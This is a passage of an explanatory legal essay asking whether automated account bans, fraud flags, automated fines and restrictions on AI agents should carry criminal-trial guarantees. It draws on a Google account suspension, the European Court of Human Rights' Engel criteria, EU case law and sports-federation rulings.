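# When automated enforcement against users and AI agents should carry criminal-style procedural guarantees

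## What is automated enforcement, and what would criminal-style guarantees add?

Automated enforcement means detecting suspected rule-breaking and imposing a consequence for it, mainly or wholly by software. Online platforms close accounts this way, banks block payments, and tax and traffic authorities issue penalties. Some companies now also use it against AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing, buying or posting on someone's behalf. The people affected often learn of the accusation and the consequence at the same moment. Under European human rights law, a person facing a measure that amounts in substance to a criminal charge has the rights of a defendant, whatever national law calls the measure. How far that rule reaches, and whether it should reach further, is disputed.

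A case from November 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. On 28 November Noah Dunnagan, an engineer at the cloud company Railway, posted a screenshot on X showing that Google had disabled his account. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reported that he had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's app for coding with AI agents. The app required an identity check before he could use its models, and he lost the account while trying to complete it. The harm was limited because this was a secondary account. But Google had disabled the entire account, which prevents a user from signing in to Gmail, Photos, Drive or any outside service where they log in with Google.

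Google notified Dunnagan that someone appeared to have created or used the account with several other accounts to violate its policies, possibly with a computer program or bot. The company would consider the account for deletion from 24 October 2027 (Copes, *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*, 2026). Google did not tell him what had triggered the measure, as the Japanese technology site すまほん!! noted (*虚偽説明？またGeminiでGoogleアカBAN報告、「想定外」として調査へ*, 2026).

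Millions of people saw the post, and Google restored the account within a day. Dunnagan then explained that he had recently activated a gifted trial on the account after leaving it unused for some time, and this combination seems to have triggered Google's fraud detection. On 30 November Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and denied any link to his use of AI products. Its automated systems, which look for signs of hijacking or abuse, had produced a false positive, meaning they wrongly identified an innocent person as a violator.

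That explanation doesn't fit the notice well, because a lock against hijacking protects the owner from a thief, while the notice treated the owner as the suspect. Google's statement covers both hijacking and abuse, so the same system may well handle both, but a user who reads such a notice cannot tell whether Google is protecting them or accusing them.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced wider use of text-message verification so that more people could unlock their own accounts within seconds. The company was also reviewing its systems to reduce false positives (IANS, *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity*, 2026). On 1 December it rewrote the Antigravity terms. A user who breaches them can now lose access only to Antigravity, not to the rest of their Google account, and can appeal (Sharma, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*,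 2026).

Most of the coverage called Dunnagan's suspension a ban, but a suspension is temporary and a ban is permanent. His suspension would have become a ban if he had done nothing and nobody at Google had noticed. Somebody did notice, because the post went viral and a Google DeepMind employee replied to it. Most people in the same position have only the appeal form. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that some users said files and emails had vanished by the time they got back in, though Google maintains that a temporary lock deletes nothing.

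### From detection to appeal

Automated enforcement has four stages: detection, decision, consequence and appeal. At the detection stage, software flags a pattern that resembles past violations. The pattern may consist entirely of permitted acts, such as leaving an account idle or accepting a free trial.

The decision is the step from "this looks suspicious" to "this is a breach, and we will act on it". It is easy to miss because software can take that step the instant it detects something suspicious. Google writes on its help page *Your account is disabled* that it "automatically detects and disables accounts made for abuse". There may be no human decision between detecting an account and disabling it. In March 2023, Google added to its published policy information on the role of automation in disabling accounts created in bulk.

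The user can then no longer sign in, and Google notifies them by email or text message only in some cases. They may be able to download their data, though Google can withhold that option after certain violations.

The last step is the appeal, which the user submits by pressing a button and filling in a text box. Most reviews take two business days, according to Google's *Recovering a disabled account*. For some violations, Google reviews at most two appeals and closes any later ones. European Union residents and citizens may have further options. The account stays disabled throughout, and if the appeal fails and the user does nothing more, the disabling becomes permanent.

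An ordinary criminal trial starts with the accusation, followed by the evidence and the defence, then the verdict, and finally the penalty. In automated enforcement the penalty comes first, and users can defend themselves only afterwards, by messaging the company that imposed it. This reversal probably matters more to the person affected than the absence of a human does, because an employee who approved every flag before the account was suspended would leave the user in much the same position.

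Four kinds of measure follow this pattern closely enough to compare. Account bans and suspensions are the most familiar, and private companies impose nearly all of them.

A fraud flag is a mark or score that identifies a person or transaction as suspected of fraud. Its effects can be hard to trace, because the flag is only information until someone acts on it. A single flag can set off a chain of consequences like the one the developer Ed Andersen described the same weekend as Dunnagan's post. He wrote that he had tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone and found his Google Payments account frozen, and that the freeze then stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. He did not lose the Google account itself, though that detail got lost as the complaint spread.

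An automated fine is a monetary penalty, usually imposed by a public body. For example, a camera records a speeding car and a computer sends the owner a penalty notice, or a tax authority's software adds a surcharge to a late return. Automated fines are the least novel of the four, and European courts have the most settled law on them.

Restrictions on AI agents are the newest kind. An operator may block an agent, limit what it can do or withdraw the access it runs on. Under Antigravity's new terms, for example, a developer may run it as a subagent inside another coding tool, but may not pool accounts with other people or reuse the login in certain unofficial ways, as Copes explains. If Google withdraws access, the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) bears the loss, even if the principal did not choose the step that broke the rule.

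### What Article 6 gives to a litigant and to a defendant

The law on when an accusation calls for a trial comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that now binds 46 states and is separate from European Union law. Individuals who believe a state has violated their Convention rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, usually after trying the national courts. They cannot complain there about a company.

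Article 6 is the right to a fair trial. Its first paragraph covers decisions about someone's "civil rights and obligations" and decisions on "any criminal charge" against them, which lawyers call the civil limb and the criminal limb. The civil limb applies to disputes over a right that domestic law recognises, at least on arguable grounds (Zalar 2023, *Fair Trial Guarantees in the Jurisprudence of the European Court*). Contract disputes are the standard example, so the civil limb normally applies when a user sues a platform for closing an account. It governs how the national court handles the lawsuit, not how the platform handled the account.

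In a civil dispute, everyone has the following:

- They can bring the dispute before a court.
- The court is independent, impartial and established by law.
- Each side gets a reasonable opportunity to put its case, without a handicap against its opponent.
- The hearing and the judgment are public, with exceptions for matters such as national security or the protection of children.
- The decision comes within a reasonable time.

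All of this holds in criminal cases too. The European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper from the Court's registry for a seminar of judges, makes the point expressly for access to a court and for the balance between the parties. The second and third paragraphs of Article 6 then add protections that only a person facing a criminal charge can claim:

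- The court must presume the accused innocent until someone proves guilt according to law.
- The authorities must tell the accused promptly, in detail and in a language they understand, what the accusation is and what it rests on.
- The accused must have adequate time and facilities to prepare a defence.
- They may defend themselves or choose a lawyer, and the state must pay for one if they cannot and justice requires it.
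- They may question the witnesses against them, and call their own on the same terms.
- They get an interpreter free of charge if they need one.

Two recent judgments illustrate the gap. *Fišić v. Croatia* (29 October 2026), from the updates to the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 6 Civil* guide, concerned a bidder for a lease of municipal property who could not get any court to review the mayor's decision. *B.G. v. North Macedonia* (3 November 2026), from the updates to the Court's *Article 6 Criminal* guide, concerned a man whose conviction rested on testimony that the victim gave before the trial, when neither he nor his lawyer was present. Unlike the bidder, he had been before a court, and the issue was whether he had been able to test the evidence.

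Under the criminal list, Dunnagan would have learned that Google's accusation rested on an idle account and a gifted trial, and he could have answered it in a sentence. Google would have had to prove its claim about a network of bot accounts, and could not have left him to disprove it. Someone outside Google would have decided the case. The civil list also includes an outside decision, but to get one the user has to sue, pay for the case and live without the account in the meantime.

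### Why the label matters

Whether a measure counts as criminal matters because the requirements of a fair hearing are stricter under the criminal limb of Article 6, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). "Criminal charge" has its own meaning under the Convention, so that governments cannot avoid these requirements by redrafting a statute. An offence that a country has moved from its criminal code into administrative regulation may still qualify. To decide whether it does, the Court applies the Engel criteria, named after a 1976 case against the Netherlands. It considers how domestic law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and how severe a penalty the person risks.

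Even when a penalty counts as criminal, the Court accepts that the guarantees need not apply as strictly outside the traditional core of criminal law. Its examples are tax surcharges and minor traffic offences, which are similar to automated fines. Much of the practical argument is therefore about which guarantees can be relaxed, and by how much.

There are reasonable arguments against extending the label. Many of these systems are useful because they act quickly. If a thief has taken over an email account, a lock that waits for a hearing is useless to the owner. Guarantees designed for a few serious accusations could also make it impossible to deal with a great many small ones, and a spammer who registers thousands of accounts with a script has no plausible claim to a lawyer for each. But a company with billions of users and a very low error rate will still lock out many innocent people,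 and the less effort an accusation takes, the less the accuser loses by being wrong.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, complained during the Google affair that the company could ban an account with "No warning. No due process." His complaint combines three questions that have different answers.

One question is whether the law applies the guarantees today. The Court defines a charge as an official notification, from the competent authority, of an allegation that someone has committed a criminal offence. Google's notice to Dunnagan resembled a charge, since it named a violation and threatened a consequence. But Google is a private company enforcing its own terms, and the Convention binds states, so under present law he did not face a criminal charge. A driver who gets an automated speeding fine from a public authority may well face one.

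Another question is whether the guarantees should apply by analogy, because losing an email account, a source of income or access to payments can hurt more than a modest fine. The argument for this is moral and political, though it borrows from the law, and it can succeed even where the legal claim fails. It has to be made separately for each guarantee, since a good argument for disclosing the evidence may be a poor one for free legal aid.

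Google gives users some form of notice and an appeal. For Antigravity and Gemini, it describes its standard approach as a warning first, followed by the loss of that one service. None of this amounts to a presumption of innocence, since the account stays off until the user wins. The text-message check, the change Google promoted most, does not provide one either, and InternetUA's *Google розширює відновлення акаунтів через SMS* (2026) reports that it will not work every time. The check can show that the person locked out holds the phone number on file. That is useful when a hijacking is suspected, but it does not address the allegation in Dunnagan's notice that the account belonged to a group run in breach of Google's rules.

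## How do the Engel criteria decide whether a measure is criminal?

The Engel criteria come from *Case of Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled on complaints from five Dutch conscripts whose commanding officers had disciplined them in 1970 and 1971. The commander investigated the matter, heard the soldier and chose the penalty. The soldier could then complain to a more senior officer and finally to the Supreme Military Court, which heard disciplinary cases in private.

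The penalties varied widely. A soldier under light arrest carried on with his duties but otherwise had to stay at home or in barracks. Strict arrest meant a locked cell for everyone below officer rank. Committal to a disciplinary unit, the harshest penalty, lasted three to six months and applied only to privates. Two of the five men served it. They could not leave at all for the first month, and they spent their nights locked in a cell.

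| Soldier | Accusation | Penalty at stake on appeal | Criminal charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter van der Wiel | Came back from leave four hours late after his car broke down | Four days' light arrest | No |
| Cornelis Engel | Left home while on sick leave to attend a meeting of the conscripts' union, then ignored two punishments | Two days' strict arrest | No |
| Gerrit Jan de Wit | Drove a jeep recklessly and was slow to carry out an order | Three months in a disciplinary unit | Yes |
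| Johannes Dona and Willem Schul | Edited an issue of the union's journal that attacked a general | Three months (Dona) and four months (Schul) in a disciplinary unit | Yes |

Dutch law treated all five cases as disciplinary. The Dutch government thought Article 6 did not apply to any of them, and the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Court, agreed. The Court found that it applied to three. Van der Wiel had never risked losing his liberty, and the two days that Engel faced were too short to make his case criminal. The other three had risked three or four months in a disciplinary unit, which the Court considered serious enough. De Wit's penalty was reduced on appeal to twelve days of a milder form of arrest, but the Court judged his case by the penalty he had initially risked.

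The only breach the Court found in the three men's cases was that the hearings had taken place in private. It accepted that the Supreme Military Court was independent and had acted quickly. It added that the Netherlands had no duty to prosecute the men before a court martial, which might have gone worse for them. The army could keep its disciplinary procedure as long as the procedure met Article 6. Similarly, if a tax office or traffic authority imposes a penalty that is criminal in substance, it must provide the Article 6 guarantees, but the state does not have to move the offence into the criminal code.

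### Why "criminal" has a meaning of its own

All the Convention states distinguish disciplinary from criminal proceedings, and in 1976 the Court accepted that they may. Disciplinary penalties are usually lighter and stay off a person's criminal record. The Court calls the Convention's meaning of "criminal" autonomous because a state's own label must not decide whether Article 6 applies.

This autonomy works in only one direction. The Court scrutinises a state's choice to keep an accusation out of its criminal law. When a state makes something a crime, the accused gets the guarantees, so the Court has no reason to interfere unless the state has criminalised the normal exercise of a Convention right.

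"Charge" also has its own meaning under the Convention, which covers some informal-looking letters. In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), a prosecutor wrote to a trader about the closure of his business and invited him to pay a sum to avoid prosecution. The European Court of Human Rights' guide lists that letter as a criminal charge. Many automated penalty notices similarly let the recipient end the matter by paying.

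The Court limited its reasoning in *Engel* to military service, but it has since applied the same criteria to prison discipline, tax surcharges, customs offences, competition law and road traffic.

### The three criteria in order

The Court first looks at how domestic law classifies the offence. If domestic law treats it as criminal, the criminal limb applies. Otherwise, the classification is only a starting point, and the Court then examines what the procedure involves.

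The nature of the offence carries more weight. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the judges can take six factors into account:

- The rule may bind everyone, as a speed limit does, or only a particular group, such as soldiers. A general rule points towards a criminal offence.
- A public body with statutory powers of enforcement may have started the proceedings. This also points towards a criminal offence, and it is an obvious difficulty for anyone who wants to apply the test to a company.
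- The rule may aim to punish or deter. A rule that only makes good a loss points the other way.
- The rule may protect general interests of society that criminal law usually protects.
- The penalty may depend on a finding of guilt.
- Other European states may treat comparable procedures as criminal.

A measure can be criminal without meeting all six factors. The factor about guilt shows why a strict checklist would work badly. In *Benham v. the United Kingdom* (1996), magistrates could jail a man over an unpaid local tax only if he had wilfully refused to pay or been culpably careless, and this requirement helped to make the proceedings criminal. Software that issues a penalty when it detects a pattern often doesn't check for fault. If a finding of guilt were essential, an authority could avoid the criminal limb by never asking whether anyone was to blame.

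The remaining criterion is severity, which the Court judges by the maximum penalty the law allows, whatever the authority imposes. Imprisonment as a punishment is nearly always enough to make a measure criminal. In *Blokhin v. Russia* (2016), the authorities had placed a boy in a detention centre for juvenile offenders. The Court held that his loss of liberty created a presumption that the proceedings were criminal, which only entirely exceptional circumstances could rebut. For an automated fine, the statutory maximum matters much more than the sum on the notice.

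Either the nature of the offence or the severity of the penalty can be enough to make a measure criminal. An offence that is criminal by nature remains so even if the penalty is small, and a severe enough penalty may make a measure criminal even if the offence looks disciplinary. When neither criterion gives a clear answer alone, the Court considers them together, as it did in *Bendenoun v. France* (1994), a case about tax surcharges. It found the charge criminal because of four features combined, none of them decisive alone: the tax rules covered all citizens as taxpayers, the surcharge went beyond compensating the treasury, its purpose was to deter and punish, and the amount was substantial.

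### A traffic fine, a struck-off lawyer and two absent advocates

*Öztürk v. Germany* (1984) is the decision most directly relevant to automated fines. Abdulbaki Öztürk, a Turkish citizen living in Germany, had hit a parked car, and the local authority fined him 60 marks. Germany had by then moved minor traffic offences from its criminal law to a separate law of regulatory offences. Öztürk contested the fine in court with an interpreter, and the state billed him for the interpreter's fee, which was slightly more than the fine. The right to a free interpreter falls under the criminal limb of Article 6, so whether he owed the fee depended on whether his offence counted as criminal.

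The Court did not object to decriminalisation as such. It held, however, that the rule Öztürk had broken applied to all road users, that the fine was meant to punish and deter, and that most other Convention states still treated such offences as criminal. The small size of the fine made no difference. Öztürk won, and since then a state that transfers traffic penalties to an administrative office has had to assume that the criminal limb may still apply.

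*Müller-Hartburg v. Austria* (2013) had the opposite outcome, although far more was at stake. An Austrian lawyer faced disciplinary proceedings that could end with a fine or his removal from the register of lawyers. The Court considered the offence disciplinary by nature because the rule applied only to members of the bar and was meant to make them follow their profession's standards. The possible penalties did not make the case criminal either. He had never risked prison, and although the possible fine was large enough to look punitive, that was not sufficient by itself. Removal from the register was not necessarily permanent.

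The 60-mark fine counted as criminal and the loss of a profession did not, though most people would rather pay the fine. The results differ because the nature of the offence can decide a case on its own, and because the Court judges severity mainly by the prospect of prison. Someone who loses an income through an automated measure can therefore suffer more than a speeding driver and still have a weaker claim to the criminal limb.

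In *Gestur Jónsson and Ragnar Halldór Hall v. Iceland* (2020), the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, tried to clarify the test. The applicants were defence lawyers who stayed away from a large criminal trial after their request to withdraw was refused. The trial court fined each of them a million krónur, about €6,000, for contempt of court, without hearing them first. The Grand Chamber found nothing to show that Icelandic law classified the fine as criminal. It also thought it unclear whether the offence was criminal or disciplinary by nature.

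The remaining criterion was severity. Icelandic law set no upper limit on such fines, but the Grand Chamber held that this did not settle the matter. The lawyers could not be jailed for failing to pay, the fines did not appear on their criminal records, and the amounts were not excessive. The Court therefore found that the criminal limb of Article 6 did not apply. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Overview of the Court's case-law 2020* (2021), the judges also tied the meaning of "criminal" in Article 6 to its meaning in Article 7, which forbids punishment without a law in force at the time. If a measure is not criminal under the Engel test, the person it targets may therefore lose the protection of Article 7 as well.

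### The test in EU law

The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, is separate from the Strasbourg Court. It borrowed the Engel criteria to decide when the EU's own guarantees for criminal cases apply. The leading example is about farming.

In 2005 Łukasz Bonda applied for an EU payment based on the area he cultivated. He declared 212.78 hectares, but the true figure was 113.49. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber), 5 June 2012. Łukasz Marcin Bonda* (2012), the Polish farm agency refused him the payment for that year. Because he had overstated the area by more than half, it also reduced his entitlement over the following three years by an amount matching the excess. A criminal court then convicted him of subsidy fraud over the same declaration and gave him a suspended sentence of eight months and a fine.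 An appeal court threw out the prosecution, reasoning that the agency had already punished him. Under the principle of *ne bis in idem*, a state may not try or punish a person twice for the same offence in criminal proceedings, so the case depended on whether the lost aid was a criminal penalty.

The EU Court decided that the measure was not criminal. EU law, which replaced national law for this purpose, did not class it as criminal. As for the nature of the offence, the rules bound only farmers who had applied to the scheme, and the measure's purpose was to protect EU funds by temporarily excluding someone who had supplied false information. The reduction in later years would not affect a farmer who did not apply again. On severity, the Court reasoned that Bonda lost only the prospect of receiving aid.

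UK Human Rights Blog's *Down on the farm* (2012) was unimpressed, since fraud is a form of theft and a thief can normally expect punishment on top of giving the money back. The ruling deprived Bonda of a defence, because the agency's measure could no longer block his prosecution.

The weakest part of the EU Court's reasoning concerns purpose. Strasbourg's factor covers rules that punish *or deter*, while the EU Court asked only whether the measure was punitive. Yet the EU regulation behind these measures requires them to be dissuasive, meaning they are supposed to deter. The narrower question matches ordinary legal usage. Öberg notes in *The definition of criminal sanctions in the EU* that courts and commentators generally reserve "criminal" for severe sanctions meant to punish, as opposed to those that simply deter or compensate. But a court that leaves out deterrence will find fewer criminal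 penalties than one that counts it, and almost every automated penalty is meant partly to deter.

Recent cases at the Court of Justice of the European Union have mostly concerned the consequences of classifying a penalty as criminal. In *BAJI Trans*, Slovak authorities had fined the driver of a concrete mixer €200, according to eucrim's *ECJ clarifies principle lex posterior mitius*. The Slovak Supreme Administrative Court's *The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case* explains that the ruling concerns a state that later uses an option in EU law to exempt certain vehicles from the rules the driver broke. A person accused of a crime has the right to benefit from a later, more lenient law. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-544/23* (2025) extends this right to penalties that national law calls administrative, provided they are criminal in nature.

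A month earlier, in *Beach and bar management* (2025), the EU Court had considered a Bulgarian law under which a business could be fined and have its premises sealed for the same VAT offence. The minimum fine for failing to issue a till receipt was about €250. VATupdate, a tax news site, reports that the unpaid tax was about €1.35 per receipt and that no milder penalty was available. The EU Court held this incompatible with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, relying on a provision about penalties for criminal offences. Bulgaria described the fine as administrative, but the Court evidently did not treat that description as decisive.

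Compensation still falls outside the criminal category. According to VATupdate, an Advocate General concluded in a Lithuanian case that interest on late VAT was not a criminal penalty because its main purpose was to compensate. An Advocate General's advice does not bind the EU Court, but the Strasbourg Court had reached the same result on French late-payment interest in 2002.

### The closed-group argument

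*Engel*, *Müller-Hartburg* and *Bonda* share the idea that people who belong to a limited circle have special duties to it, and that enforcing those duties is different from enforcing the law that binds everyone. The usual sanction takes away a position that outsiders never had. The distinction makes sense because clients would be worse off if a bar association needed a criminal trial to remove a dishonest lawyer, and a lawyer who is removed has the same legal standing as most other people.

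The cases contain two versions of the argument, though, and they lead to different results. One treats membership as a status and the other as a choice. The choice version appears most clearly in *Bonda*, where the EU Court relied on earlier rulings about operators who had "freely chosen" to join a farm-aid scheme. Conscripts fit only the status version. Van der Wiel argued before the Supreme Military Court that any punishment of a man who had not volunteered was really criminal, but the judges rejected this. In his case, the Strasbourg court later accepted that a state may in principle use disciplinary law against a serviceman who breaks a military rule, and it drew no distinction between conscripts and volunteers.

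Choosing to join a group cannot be enough to make the group closed, either. Nobody has to drive, and drivers need a licence, yet in *Öztürk* the Court treated road users as the general public. It treats taxpayers the same way, though strictly speaking nobody has to earn taxable income. Road users probably differ from lawyers because nearly everyone uses the roads in ordinary life, so the rules for them work like general law. None of these judgments sets the size at which a group stops being closed. This matters for online platforms, whose terms bind only people who have signed up, although for the largest companies that means billions of people.

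A measure against a member of a closed group can also still be criminal if it could lead to imprisonment. Prisoners are a closed group, but in *Ezeh and Connors v. the United Kingdom* (2003) the Court found disciplinary charges criminal after the two men received forty and seven extra days in custody. Parliaments may discipline their own members, but in *Demicoli v. Malta* (1991) the Court held that a contempt charge was criminal because Malta's parliament had tried an outsider, who could have been jailed for up to sixty days. When imprisonment is not a possible penalty, members of closed groups have seldom succeeded in invoking the criminal limb. Judges, bailiffs, civil servants and army officers have all failed to bring their dismissals under it.

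### Does the Court apply the test consistently?

In *The Engel criteria in the 21st century* (Human Rights Law Review, 2025), Ryan Goss argues that the European Court of Human Rights applies the criteria incoherently, with "irrational flexibility". Goss examined about a decade of the Court's case law, including *Gestur Jónsson*, the Grand Chamber's 2023 judgment in *Grosam v. the Czech Republic* and dozens of decisions that most scholars had ignored. Goss also disputes the common view that the criteria act as a check on governments, arguing that they can give cover to decisions that defer to state sovereignty or to a state's claim that the public interest justifies a restriction.

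The Court's precedents offer support for the first charge. In *Müller-Hartburg*, the judges mentioned that striking off was not necessarily permanent, which suggests that permanence would have counted towards a criminal classification. But in *Xhoxhaj v. Albania* (2021), the Court held that the proceedings were not criminal even though the judge who lost her post could never rejoin the judicial service. The Court has also treated professional bans unevenly. In *Matyjek v. Poland* (2007), it applied the criminal limb to proceedings against a man accused of making a false declaration about his past, who risked a long exclusion from certain professions. It declined to do so in other cases about screening people for links to former regimes.

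*Gestur Jónsson* supports both criticisms. Since *Engel*, the Court has measured severity by the maximum penalty a person could face. Applied consistently, that test might treat the risk as unlimited where the law sets no maximum. The Grand Chamber instead looked at the fines the two lawyers had actually received and found them moderate. *Engel* had rejected that method when it refused to judge de Wit by his reduced punishment. A state that sets no cap on fines can therefore end up better placed to avoid criminal guarantees than one that sets a high cap.

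Defenders of the Court can fairly answer the charge of incoherence. A single test has to cover soldiers, drivers, taxpayers and cartels, and no formula could do that without some judgment. The outcomes are also more consistent than the reasoning. A punitive rule that binds the public is usually criminal even when the fine is tiny, and a rule for a closed group is usually not criminal unless someone risks prison. This pattern alone would predict most of the cases correctly. *Müller-Hartburg* and *Xhoxhaj*, for example, differ on permanence, but in both the Court held that the measure was not criminal.

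Goss seems right about the Court's deference at the edges of the Engel test, where penalties that exclude people without imprisoning them tend to fall. A person can usually still go to court when a measure is not classed as criminal. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), about doctors facing professional discipline, the Court did not decide whether the proceedings were criminal, because the civil limb of Article 6 already applied. But a person accused by mistake most needs the presumption of innocence and the right to challenge the evidence in detail, which Article 6 spells out only for criminal charges. The Court already relaxes the guarantees for minor offences, so it could accept a doubtful case as criminal and ask less of the state, instead of choosing between a full criminal trial and none of its specific protections. That makes its refusal to treat the penalty in *Gestur Jónsson*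 as criminal harder to defend.

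## Can the test reach a private company's decisions?

The test usually cannot reach a private company's decisions, because the Convention binds only states. The Engel criteria also fit a public accuser better than a private one. In *Benham v. the United Kingdom* (1996), a man was jailed over an unpaid local tax after a magistrates' hearing at which he risked up to three months in prison and had no lawyer. The Court could hold that the state should have given him a free lawyer because it classed the proceedings as criminal. One reason it gave for doing so was that a public authority had brought them under statutory powers of enforcement. A platform that closes an account can rely only on its contract with the user.

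The accuser's identity is the weaker of these two obstacles, because it is only one factor in assessing the nature of the offence, and the others could outweigh it. The rule that only states answer for breaches of the Convention cannot be outweighed, so anyone who wants to bring a platform's ban within Article 6 has to find something that a state did or failed to do.

Sports federations are the closest precedent. Like platforms, they write their own rules, investigate breaches and ban people, and a banned athlete usually has no rival federation to join.

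### Bans by sports federations

Three of the applicants in *Ali Rıza and Others v. Turkey* (2020) were amateur footballers whom the Turkish Football Federation had suspended for a year for influencing the result of a match. The European Court of Human Rights applied the Engel criteria as it would for a public authority. Turkish law at the time treated the conduct only as a disciplinary offence. The Court described the conduct as unsportsmanlike and contrary to fair play, and noted that the players had risked a ban of at most three years. It concluded that the charge was not criminal, whether it considered the criteria separately or together.

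The Court did not rely on the federation's private status, which might suggest that the test can apply even when the accuser is private. But the federation is a poor comparison for a company, because Turkish legislation and the constitution sent football disputes to the sport's own tribunals. The reasoning is also thin. The judges dealt with the point in one paragraph and did not explain why a penalty for match-fixing, which comes close to fraud, should count as a question of sportsmanship.

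The civil limb did not cover the amateurs either, which left them without any protection under Article 6. Their rules allowed them only expenses, so the ban had not affected a profession. They argued that Turkish clubs often pay amateurs in practice, and submitted press reports and other players' contracts, but they produced no contract or proof of payment of their own. A user who loses an account that earned no money might expect the same result, but is probably better placed because a claim for breach of contract is a standard civil dispute.

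Two other applicants did have money at stake. Ali Rıza, a professional player, had to pay his club damages for ending his contract unlawfully, and an assistant referee had lost earnings after the federation downgraded him from the top level to the provincial one. Both had to take their disputes to the federation's Arbitration Committee, whose decisions no court could review. The Turkish government argued that football disputes were a special category to which Article 6 did not apply. The Court disagreed and found that the committee was not sufficiently independent of the federation's board.

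*Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018) concerned a tribunal with weaker links to any state. The Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne belongs to a private foundation and hears appeals against sports bodies' decisions from around the world. It had ordered the footballer Adrian Mutu to pay damages to Chelsea, his former club, and had upheld a two-year doping suspension against the speed skater Claudia Pechstein. Both appealed to Switzerland's highest court, which dismissed their appeals and so gave the awards legal force. Switzerland was responsible for what its judges had approved, so the Strasbourg Court could examine the arbitration.

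Pechstein invoked the presumption of innocence, but the Court chose to examine all her complaints under the general right to a fair hearing. It had no doubt that her suspension was a civil matter, since her right to pursue her occupation was at stake. It then asked whether she had freely given up her right to an ordinary court by accepting an arbitration clause. Unlike a construction company, which can look for another customer if it dislikes such a clause, Pechstein had to accept it or stop earning her living as a skater. The Court therefore treated the arbitration as compulsory, even though the skating union had imposed it without any law requiring it. Compulsory arbitration must meet the requirements of Article 6. She failed to show that the tribunal was biased, but won because it had refused her a public hearing.

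The reasoning in *Mutu and Pechstein* gives platform users limited protection. Most of them can already sue in an ordinary court, and Article 6 then imposes no requirements on the company's own appeal procedure. Pechstein's argument would help a user whose contract ruled out the courts and who had no comparable service to turn to, but that user would get only a fair civil hearing, not the specific rights of a criminal defendant.

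### Bans that a state orders or requests

The criminal limb itself could apply if a state used a platform to impose a penalty. Suppose an authority accused someone of an offence and ordered companies to close that person's accounts as punishment. The companies would only be carrying out the order. The person could challenge the state, and judges would apply the Engel criteria to the order as usual.

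Requests are harder to deal with than orders because the company still makes the decision. In 2018 the European Commission recommended that hosting services generally remove terrorist content within an hour of a referral from a government agency. *Using Terms and Conditions to apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* (Quintais, Appelman and Ó Fathaigh, 2023) explains that the Commission also wanted these services to say in their terms that they would not store such material. A removal that began with an agency could then look to the user like a company enforcing its own contract. Critics call this kind of policy privatised enforcement and fear that it leads companies to remove lawful speech as well.

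Whether a company is acting for the state or for itself can also change from one decision to the next. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, compares a platform that enforces rules made by a legislature to a bureaucracy carrying out delegated work. When the same platform restricts lawful content, he thinks it is better seen as a business seeking profit. He adds that the two roles are inextricably mixed in daily practice. A user who gets a ban notice has little chance of telling which role the platform was acting in.

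Under the Strasbourg Court's case law, a state can be responsible for private acts that violate Convention rights if its authorities acquiesced or connived in them. This is difficult to prove, as a dispute in the United States showed. In July 2023 a federal judge restricted several government agencies from contacting social media companies about moderation. The Supreme Court threw out a narrower version of that order in 2024, because the plaintiffs had not adequately linked the restrictions on their posts to the officials' contacts with the companies. American law on standing differs from the Convention, but a European user would have the same trouble finding out who had written to the platform and what effect it had.

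A user who could prove the state's involvement would still have to show that the ban was criminal by its nature or severity. So this route covers few cases, and a government can avoid most of them by quietly requesting a ban instead of formally ordering it.

### The state's duty to protect people from private power

The Convention also sometimes requires states to protect people from one another. In *Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), a private company that owned a town centre refused to let campaigners collect signatures there. The Strasbourg Court found no violation because the campaigners could campaign in other ways. It left open the possibility that a state would have to step in if a private owner's refusal made any effective exercise of free expression impossible. That standard would be hard to meet for an account ban, because someone banned from one social network can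 usually post on another, even if hardly anyone will see it.

The South African runner Caster Semenya went further with her challenge to private rules. World Athletics, a private association based in Monaco, required her to lower her natural testosterone level to compete in certain women's events. Her challenge failed at the Court of Arbitration for Sport and then before Switzerland's highest court. In July 2025 the Grand Chamber declined to consider her complaints about private life and discrimination because Switzerland had too little connection with them. *The ECtHR's Final Ruling in Semenya v Switzerland*, a commentary, points out that this could be seen as a step back from an earlier decision in her favour. A user who lives in a Convention state and sues a platform there should not face the same jurisdictional problem.

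Semenya's complaint about the hearing succeeded. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that sports governing bodies regulate people's activity and restrict their rights much as a public body would, although no public law governs them. When such a body forces an athlete into arbitration over rights that national law treats as fundamental, the reviewing court must examine the case with particular rigour. The Grand Chamber found that the Swiss judges had fallen short, partly because they interpreted their power to review the award so narrowly. Verfassungsblog's *The Finish Line of Caster Semenya’s Judicial Marathon* attributes the stricter scrutiny to the combination of two facts, that the athlete had no choice about arbitration and that the federations that imposed it also govern the sport.

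The largest platforms have power over the people who depend on them comparable to World Athletics' power over athletes, and *Semenya* is the best Strasbourg authority for that comparison. But the judgment places the duty on the national court, and does not require World Athletics, or any company, to give a hearing before it acts.

### Fundamental rights inside private contracts

National law can require that. German courts have gone furthest, through the doctrine of indirect horizontal effect. Under this doctrine, constitutional rights do not generally bind private parties in their dealings with each other, but judges must take them into account when interpreting ordinary private law.

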